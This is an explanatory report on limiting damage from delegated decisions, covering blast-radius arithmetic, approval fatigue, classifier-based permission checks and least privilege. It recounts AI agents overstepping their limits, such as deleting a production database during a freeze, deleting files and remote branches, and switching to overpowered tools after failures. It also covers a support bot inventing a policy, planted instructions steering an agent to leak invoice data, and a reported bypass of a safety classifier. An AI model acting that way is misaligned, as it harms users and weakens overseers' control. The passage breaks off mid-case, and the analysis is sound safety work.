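# Limiting the damage of delegated decisions: scope limits, stop mechanisms, appeals and reversal in automated systems

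## Why decisions made within someone's authority still go wrong

A delegated decision is one that a person, organisation or machine makes for someone else, called the principal, using authority the principal has handed over. A clerk makes one when settling a benefit claim for a ministry, as does an insurer's software when it turns down a treatment, or a coding assistant when it deletes files for a programmer.

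Delegation saves the principal effort only if the principal does not check every decision, so some wrong decisions will take effect before anyone notices them. To keep the damage small, engineers, lawyers and administrators limit what a single decision can affect, try new rules on a few cases, build switches that halt a faulty system, reverse what it did, and give the people it harmed a way to object. Preventing deciders from overstepping their powers is not enough, because they can also get decisions wrong that they have every right to make.

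### What authority covers

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes delegation as the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with a task. Authority here means the power to act for the principal within the bounds the principal has set.

Under American law, as described in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wishes the agent to act in that way. The test concerns the agent's belief at the moment of acting, so an act can be authorized even if it turns out badly or the principal didn't want it. For example, if a boss asks for "the usual paper", an office manager who reasonably takes that to mean last year's brand has authority to order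 it, even if the boss had meant to switch.

Courts have long made a similar distinction between acting outside their powers and making a mistake within them. In *Lamar v. United States* (1916), a man convicted of impersonating a congressman argued that the trial court had no jurisdiction because the indictment described no federal crime. Justice Holmes answered for the Supreme Court that jurisdiction depends on what a court has the power to decide, and that a mistaken ruling can still fall within that power. The trial court had the power to try federal crimes, and a mistake in one case would not remove it. Ryu (2023), in *Administrative Jurisdiction*, applies the distinction to public authorities, separating errors that take an authority outside its power from those that leave it within its power, even if they make the decision unlawful.

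After the *Anisminic* case, English judges moved away from the idea that an agency could make an error of law without exceeding its jurisdiction, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Guidance on answering the critical questions*. For most legal purposes, an English official who misreads a statute has therefore acted outside the power to decide. The label changes little for a claimant who has lost a payment, and "authorised but wrong" can still mean that the decider was permitted to make the decision but was mistaken about the facts, the rule or what the principal wanted.

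Whether an act was authorised is a separate question from whether it did harm. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's production database during an explicit freeze on code and actions. The agent exceeded its authority rather than choosing poorly within it, because the founder had ruled out any change. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 695 incidents collected from two public repositories. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless unauthorised act, in which a hypothetical user called Emily asks an agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also deletes a handful of promotions, none of which she needed.

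Malice is a separate issue because it concerns motive. A clerk who refuses claims from people he dislikes may be using a power he really has. The Restatement sets separate duties to act loyally for the principal's benefit and to stay within actual authority. Economists study disloyalty as the principal-agent problem, in which the agent's motives differ from the principal's. Disloyalty is a real problem, but many wrong decisions can be explained without it. *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* draws on nurses' own accounts and reports that sixteen errors involved slips and lapses, five came from flawed planning, and one was a violation of the rules. People probably under-report their own violations, but loyal nurses doing their assigned work still gave many wrong doses.

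### What the system accepts and what the principal meant

Permission is much cruder in a computer system than in law. If an account has the right to delete a file, the system carries out the deletion whether or not the principal meant to allow it.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark to test the gap between what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks, each of which left the unauthorised action technically possible. For instance, an agent could delete files in its workspace even if the user had not allowed it to. Over 6,864 runs with four recent models, the agents took an unauthorised action 19.2% of the time. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completion is no evidence that the agent stayed within its authority. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often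 under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when they encountered maliciously planted instructions (17.6%). Because every task was based on a case where an agent had already gone too far, the comparisons within the benchmark are more informative than the overall rate, which is a poor guide to everyday use.

Unauthorised actions often look helpful. In the experiment for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's stated goals. These included an unrequested phone call to the airport and a look through the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. A user might welcome either action even though the task didn't authorise it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommended that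 permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

Principals cannot close the gap through better instructions alone. Economists call contracts incomplete because nobody can specify every contingency in advance (*Behavioural feasible set*, 2026). Tomašev and colleagues point out that experts may also leave out details because they assume knowledge the delegate does not have. The delegate may not ask for those details if the instruction falls within what organisation theorists call the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. A small misunderstanding can then pass unquestioned through a whole chain of agents.

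### Four ways to be wrong

James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, separated failures of execution from failures of planning. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* describes his scheme, in which a slip or lapse is an unintended departure from the plan, a mistake comes from an inadequate plan, and a violation is deliberate. For delegated decisions, sorting errors by what the decider got wrong is more useful. The decider can be wrong about the facts, the instruction, the rule, or whether a rule fits the case.

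The simplest cause is getting the facts wrong. One nurse in the mental health study gave a patient co-codamol instead of the prescribed codeine. The prescription had recently changed from co-codamol, and the nurse, who was busy, went by the old one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system of the company's coding agent, includes a similar case in its incident log. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster. The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else.

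A person or system that misreads an instruction may know all the facts and still do the wrong thing. A newly qualified nurse in the same study misunderstood how to dose "when required" medicines over 24 hours, because nobody had explained it well. In another entry from Anthropic's log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a code project, stored on the user's own machine or a remote server. The agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Misreadings also come closest to exceeding the decider's authority. Under the Restatement's test, an agent that misreads an instruction stays within its authority if its reading was reasonable. Anthropic applies a stricter standard to its agent, treating anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised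 until the user says otherwise.

A decider can also faithfully follow a wrong rule. *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis* found that junior doctors decided to run tests such as an electrocardiogram before checking that the patient's airway was clear. Repeating the procedure more carefully would not have helped, because the steps were in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues recount that the software company Cursor's AI support agent, which answered customers under the name "Sam", told them a login bug was the result of a policy allowing one device per subscription. No such policy existed, and some customers reportedly cancelled.

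Decisions can also go wrong when a sound rule is applied to a case it does not fit. *Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork*, a guide for surgeons, gives the example of prescribing a standard drug dose after misjudging the patient's weight. This could also be classed as a decision based on wrong facts, but it differs in that the dosing rule should not be rewritten in response. Letting an agent do what its user has agreed to is also a sound rule. But Anthropic found that the classifier it uses in place of human approval sometimes treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's history.

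Anthropic also distinguishes between overeager actions and honest mistakes by software agents. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve, such as using a password it found. An agent making an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a private test copy. Anthropic counts the deleted branches as overeagerness. The cancelled job looks more like an honest mistake, although the agent was also overeager in guessing when it could have asked. The two problems need different fixes. A more precise request would probably have prevented the deletion of the remote branches. It would have helped less with the cluster job, because the user had already said whose job to cancel and the agent lacked a reliable way to find it.

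### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

The damage an error does depends heavily on whether the next decider will repeat it. A benefits office that decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 1% wrong makes about 100 mistakes a day. If many clerks share the work and err independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or just under 10, so nearly every day will bring between 70 and 130 mistakes, in no particular pattern. A claimant who applies again will probably get a different clerk, and has a 99% chance of a correct answer.

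Suppose one program replaces the clerks and miscalculates the income of people whose employers pay them every four weeks. If these people make up 1% of claimants, the program still makes an average of 100 mistakes a day, but the mistakes all affect the same group, and applying again produces the same refusal. Australia's Robodebt scheme made this kind of error. Its faulty method of averaging income produced wrong debts for welfare recipients across the country.

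A shared rule also makes the total harder to predict. If the office sees a 1% chance before launch that its new program will get every case wrong, and a 99% chance that it will get every case right, the expected number of mistakes is again 100 a day. But the standard deviation is about 995, a hundred times larger than for the clerks. As the office grows, the spread shrinks relative to the caseload with independent clerks, but not with a single program. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches a similar result for a large group of AI agents built on the same underlying model, where part of the loss in the worst cases remains however many agents there are. The two economists work in the Federal Reserve System but write for themselves, and they describe their numerical parameters as illustrative.

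Clerks read the same manual and attend the same training, so a mistake in a circular will lead them all to make the same error. Software repeats errors faster and more exactly. An agent made by the company Lovable wrote access-control code that let in the people it should have kept out, and according to Wang and colleagues, the code went unnoticed into more than 170 apps.

Different organisations can also repeat the same decision about the same person. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that deciders who shared training data reliably tended to reject the same individuals. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that many products build on, gave mixed results that depended on how each decider adapted it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group of employers can make worse decisions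 overall by using the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any single employer. Their result concerns many firms screening applicants, so it does not apply directly to a single benefits office. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that a common algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out everywhere, and treats the loss of information from relying on one algorithm as a stronger objection.

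Repeated errors are at least easier to contain than scattered ones, which have to be found one at a time. A hundred identical mistakes have one cause, so one correction stops them all, and a search of the records can often identify everyone affected.

### A formula for the harm

Engineers use the term blast radius for everything that one wrong decision or faulty rule can affect before something else stops it. Amazon Web Services (2025) defines it similarly, as the maximum impact of a system failure or faulty change. Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use to calculate the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the loan the bank would lose and the amount outstanding. For an AI agent, they replace these with the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its blast radius.

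The blast radius of a faulty rule grows for as long as the rule stays in use, so for a system that decides every day it helps to give time a place of its own:

expected harm = r × p × T × h × (1 − ρ)

Here r is the number of decisions per day and p is the share of them that are wrong. T is the exposure time in days, from the first wrong decision of a given kind until such decisions stop. The average harm per wrong decision is h, and ρ is the share of the harm that someone later makes good, either by restoration or by compensation. Restoration returns things exactly to their earlier state, while compensation is a payment or further action that makes up for what can't be exactly restored.

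The benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a day (r) and gets 1% of them wrong (p). If each wrong decision costs a claimant $200, the 100 wrong decisions made each day cost claimants $20,000. A fault that lasts 30 days produces 3,000 wrong decisions and costs them $600,000. If the office later restores 80% of the money, claimants are still short $120,000.

Reliability engineers at Google use a similar formula to rank the risks to a service. Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, adds the average time to detect a failure to the average time to repair it, a sum that corresponds to T, then multiplies by the number of failures expected in a year and by the share of users affected. Detection time matters as well as repair time, because an office that takes four weeks to notice a fault gains little from fixing it in an hour. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging the actions of AI agents, likewise scores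 the intensity of a harm separately from its scale. A leak of passwords has the same intensity whether one person or a thousand people receive them, but the scale differs.

Each way of limiting damage mainly affects one of these terms. The table applies them one at a time to the 30-day fault, which costs $600,000 if nobody intervenes. The assumed effects illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of how well each mechanism works.

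| Mechanism | Term | Assumed effect | Remaining harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval gate: a proposed action waits until a person or a second system allows it | p | Catches half of the wrong decisions | $300,000 |
| Scope limit: a restriction, set in advance, on what a decider can reach, spend or change, or how often it can act | h or r | Caps each loss at $50 | $150,000 |
| Trial on a few cases | r | The new rule decides one claim in 100 | $6,000 |
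| Stop mechanism: a means of halting the system | T | Ends the fault after 3 days | $60,000 |
| Undoing or reversing decisions | ρ | Recovers 80% of the money | $120,000 |
| Appeal: a request that someone with power to change the decision look at it again | ρ | One affected claimant in ten appeals and gets the full $200 | $540,000 |
| Correcting every case the rule touched | ρ | Repays 95% of the money | $30,000 |

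Because the terms multiply, moderate improvements to several of them greatly reduce the loss. An approval gate that catches half the errors, a stop after three days and 80% recovery would together leave $6,000, or 1% of the original loss. The terms are not independent, however. A longer exposure time tends to lower ρ, since people move away and records disappear. Successful appeals can shorten T as well as raise ρ, if somebody notices what they have in common. The formula also omits the mechanisms' drawbacks. Halting the benefits office stops 9,900 right decisions a day along with 100 wrong ones.

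A result is also only as reliable as the guesses it is based on. Brown warns against mistaking a concrete number for a precise one and recommends aiming for estimates within a factor of ten.

### What an average leaves out

The formula measures harm in amounts that can be repaid, but some harm can't be. A claimant who loses $200 may miss the rent. If the office repays the $200 three months later, ρ is 1, even though the family may have lost its home. AURA-Eval therefore splits reversibility into two questions, whether the technical state can be restored and whether anyone can undo the consequences in the world. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to tidy a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Money could not replace the photographs if there was no backup.

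Average losses also don't show the risk of rare disasters. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $600 million in a month has an expected loss of $600,000, the same as the benefits office with its 30-day fault, but few people would regard the two as equally safe. Brown's team met this problem when they sorted risks into a grid by likelihood and impact, and found no clear answer to whether a rare catastrophe should rank above a frequent nuisance. The usual remedy is to set a limit on the worst loss, in addition to using the average.

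For irreversible losses, Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of detection or reversal can meet such a limit, so only prevention works. The proof depends heavily on the axiom that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. An approval gate that reliably held back a deletion until someone had looked at it would violate that axiom. But once an irreversible action has gone through, T and ρ can no longer reduce the loss, and any protection the principal has must already be in r, p and h.

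## What happens when people must approve every action

One way to prevent wrong decisions is to have a person approve every decision beforehand. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code worked this way by default, asking its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Requiring approval would halve the benefits office's $600,000 loss only if the reviewer caught half of the errors, and people who have to approve many actions in a row may catch far fewer.

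### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired by a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

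The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which uses a classifier to review actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in the session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If an approval step caught 13.6% of the benefits office's errors, the remaining errors would still cause a loss of $518,400.

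In Anthropic's command-by-command comparison, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier let through. Both therefore stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They were not working on their own projects, and people have less reason to protect a throwaway test environment than a database their business depends on. However, knowing that it was an evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that confirmation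 fatigue is real but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past the classifier.

An independent experiment found people more vigilant, but still not reliable enough to depend on. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants had to allow or deny each of the agent's 18 actions, and they blocked the seven that went beyond the task 59.6% of the time. Their decisions varied with the action. For example, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Seven suspicious actions out of 18 is a much higher proportion than most users would meet in a normal day, which probably kept people alert.

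Another group in that experiment saw only the ten actions that a model had referred to them, including all seven oversteps. They were no stricter with fewer prompts, approving 46% of the oversteps, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the oversteps when the system asked.

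### Why people click "approve"

Approval fatigue is engineers' term for the gradual loss of attention when people face many prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were harmless. The comparison with plans is more telling, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for the work ahead.

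Some of those rejections probably reflected a preference for another approach rather than concern about danger. But a plan also gives the reader more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format, while plans and side-by-side views of file changes are the most informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not reveal what the command would do. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

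In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better approval prompt helps. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and several steps later it asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who is shown only the next step sees no reason to object.

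The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's limits, and assigned each volunteer to one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
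| The details, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to state what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts may also have helped, but the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests, in a test where half of all requests were bad. They also took twice as long as with the bare description. At 33 seconds each, the benefits office's 10,000 daily decisions would take 92 hours to read, the work of about a dozen full-time reviewers.

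Attention can also fade over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would make the extra approvals reasonable, but the study had no direct measure of code quality. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose tended to be the ones who commented less, although better code would also need fewer comments.

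Many users turn off approval requests instead of answering them with waning attention. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule exempting some shell commands from approval, often one broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the pressure to deliver. In that case, a tool that turned repeated approvals into standing permission would be relying on decisions its users made without paying attention.

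### A classifier in place of the reviewer

Auto mode hands most of these approvals to software. Anthropic's March 2026 account describes the process:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without review. The user's own narrow exemptions also apply, but auto mode suspends those broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead too, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
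3. Everything else goes to the classifier, a separate use of a language model. A fast filter gives a one-word answer, block or allow, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the model examines it again, this time reasoning step by step before it answers.
5. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the human. If no human is available, the process ends.

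The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that an agent cannot argue its way past the check. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the user never named a particular job on a cluster, for example, the classifier's input does not show whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

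On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged later. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate of the full process could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

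The second stage misses some dangerous actions that the filter would stop, but it is worth having because it prevents many false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the filter alone would stop about nine of the ten dangerous ones, along with some 850 harmless ones. The full process would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks would still be false alarms. Letting the agent try another route avoids sending each block to the user, which would bring back some of the fatigue that auto mode is meant to relieve.

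Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 in which users approved actions manually with sessions in auto mode. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

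Unlike the experiment with paid testers, this comparison covers real work, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier projects or less experience. A model assigned the grades, and the article gives no measure of how often people agreed with them. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, auto mode would look safer than it was.

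In a harder test of the classifier, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In late August 2026 an outside researcher, Rehberger, published an attack that got past auto mode in some of his trials, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

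Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though people in a study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if someone checking a few important changes to a system they know is much more careful than a hired tester clicking through prompts. That seems likely, but the study did not test it.

### From approving to watching

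Experienced users had been giving up step-by-step approval well before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

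Anthropic interprets its findings to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but interruptions are a poor measure of how closely users are watching. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help. And stepping in prevents harm only if the user does it before the harmful action happens.

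For most actions this may be acceptable. The study also sampled 998,481 actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Requiring approval only for those would interrupt about one action in 125, which leaves a person time to read each request.

The estimate relies on Claude's judgments of individual actions, so it does not account for how several harmless-looking steps might combine, as they do in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example. Anthropic also could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the sample came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo, and the share could be much higher for an agent that deals with payments or patients.

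Based on these findings, Anthropic advised governments not to require human approval of every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agents that such a rule would slow down, but its conclusion agrees with the independent experiments, in which people who reviewed every action still let through a large share of those they should have stopped.

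### Officials who review recommendations

Unlike a programmer who approves a bad command, an official who approves a bad recommendation about somebody's benefits or bail usually doesn't suffer the consequences. The law often treats that official's review as the main safeguard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that every legal regime it covers relies on human oversight. European data protection law, for example, guarantees human intervention for some automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight.

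Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and concludes from the research that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green also argues that the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, and lets agencies and their suppliers blame the human overseer when a decision goes wrong.

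Much of Green's case concerns automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead a reviewer to follow bad advice or to miss a problem the system didn't flag. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured only how often people follow bad advice. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. These rates are fairly low, possibly because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas officials often see the recommendation first.

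*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to ordinary office work. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports, and planted errors in some of the figures. Participants corrected 82% of misspelt or mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table. They corrected 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. A benefits official might similarly notice a wrong date of birth but miss a wrong method of averaging income.

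Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also stopped "correcting" figures that were right. Offices similarly make disagreement more work when they require a written explanation only from officials who depart from the recommendation. Participants with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect, though it was only 75 pence.

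One objection to Green's conclusion is that many experiments test people who have no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site on matters they had no stake in, such as whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and three other studies that used such experts found much weaker evidence of bias. On this view, review can work if the reviewer has the time to look, the information to judge and the power to disagree. The same argument is a reason to expect that Anthropic's testers did worse than developers protecting their own systems would.

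Expertise offers only partial protection, however. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. It also cites Stevenson (2018), who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. A government that buys a tool to change decisions may find that officials accept its errors and also disregard correct recommendations.

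The conditions for good review are also expensive, and agencies usually automate to save money. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule, as Noor Hindi reports in *Green* (2025). The AI Act tries to secure some of the conditions by requiring that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override the output and have the competence and authority for the job. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then have a say in the approval. His opponents could accept that test, since they believe well-equipped reviewers would pass it.

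### Which decisions deserve approval beforehand

Approval in advance is most useful for rare decisions that would do serious, irreversible harm, so sorting actions by reversibility is a natural first step. Suppose the benefits office picks the 100 decisions a day that would do the most harm if they were wrong, such as those that cut off a family's only income. Reviewing each for 20 minutes would take 33 hours, or 40% of the time needed to glance at all 10,000 for half a minute each. The hard part is choosing the 100, because a serious mistake that looks routine won't be selected for approval. Appeals can catch some of these mistakes by having the reviewer look at a case after someone objects.

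Human approval is also more useful when the person knows something the system doesn't. The user who typed "cancel my job" could have said immediately whether the job the agent had found was theirs, but would be little help in judging whether a long shell command was safe. For a command like that, the tester study favours the classifier, and requiring human approval as well would add little except delay.

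Reviewing a rule or plan can be a better use of attention than reviewing the actions that follow from it. When the benefits office's program miscalculates four-weekly pay, the wrong refusals look like ordinary ones, and an official who reviews each refusal may approve 100 wrong ones a day. Someone who tests the rule on a few four-weekly payslips before launch needs to find the fault only once, and has a good chance of doing so.

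An office can test its review process, whichever decisions it covers, by slipping known errors into the queue, much as the vendor did with Anthropic's testers. If the reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the office should not rely on them to prevent wrong decisions. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long unbroken runs of approvals. The other 9,900 decisions a day will take effect without anyone reading them, so limits on the damage they can do must be in place beforehand.

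## Limits on what one decision can touch

Scope limits are set in advance and don't require anyone to judge whether a particular decision is right, so they can cover the 9,900 decisions a day that nobody at the benefits office reads. But they restrict correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

If an online shop lets a software agent issue refunds, it could limit the agent in several ways, but each limit would still allow some damage.

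| Kind of limit | For the refund agent | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to data and tools | It can read orders and issue refunds, but not change prices | Refunds to the wrong customers |
| Money per action | No refund above $100 | Many small wrong refunds |
| Actions per minute | No more than 20 refunds a minute | A slow fault that runs for weeks |
| Cumulative total | No more than $5,000 a day | Up to $5,000 of wrong refunds every day |
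| Expiry | Its authority lapses after each shift | Anything it does before then |
| Separate test and live systems | New versions practise on copies of orders | Faults that appear only with real customers |

### Least privilege

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. They wrote that its main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error.

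"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives the example of an airline where a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger lists for his own flights. The system won't print a list for the reservation agent, so if the police ask him for one, he has to pass the request to management and can't release the list by mistake, even if he misunderstands the rules.

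Two of their other principles concern how a system should apply such limits. The first is to refuse access unless somebody has granted it. People soon complain if an administrator forgets to grant a permission they need, but in a system that allows everything by default, a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until it causes harm. The second is to check every access, whatever route it takes.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege into five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the details of the request (such as the recipient or amount), how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent. If a shop limits only the first level, its agent might see only a refund tool but could still refund any order for any sum.

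*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested in 544 simulated tasks whether an agent would choose the narrowest tool by itself. Each task came with six tools that could all do the job, three of them more powerful than necessary. The researchers also made the narrower tools fail temporarily, for example with connection errors, to see whether the agent would try another narrow tool or switch to a powerful one.

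Six of the 11 models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks. The best, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, did so in under 10%. Failures made this much more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Newer models may do better, and the simulated failures were probably more frequent than real ones. Even so, an agent that is careful when its tools work may be less careful when they fail, which is a good reason to build the limit into the system rather than rely on the agent's choice.

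### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent got stuck in a similar way at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor's coding assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a credential mismatch.

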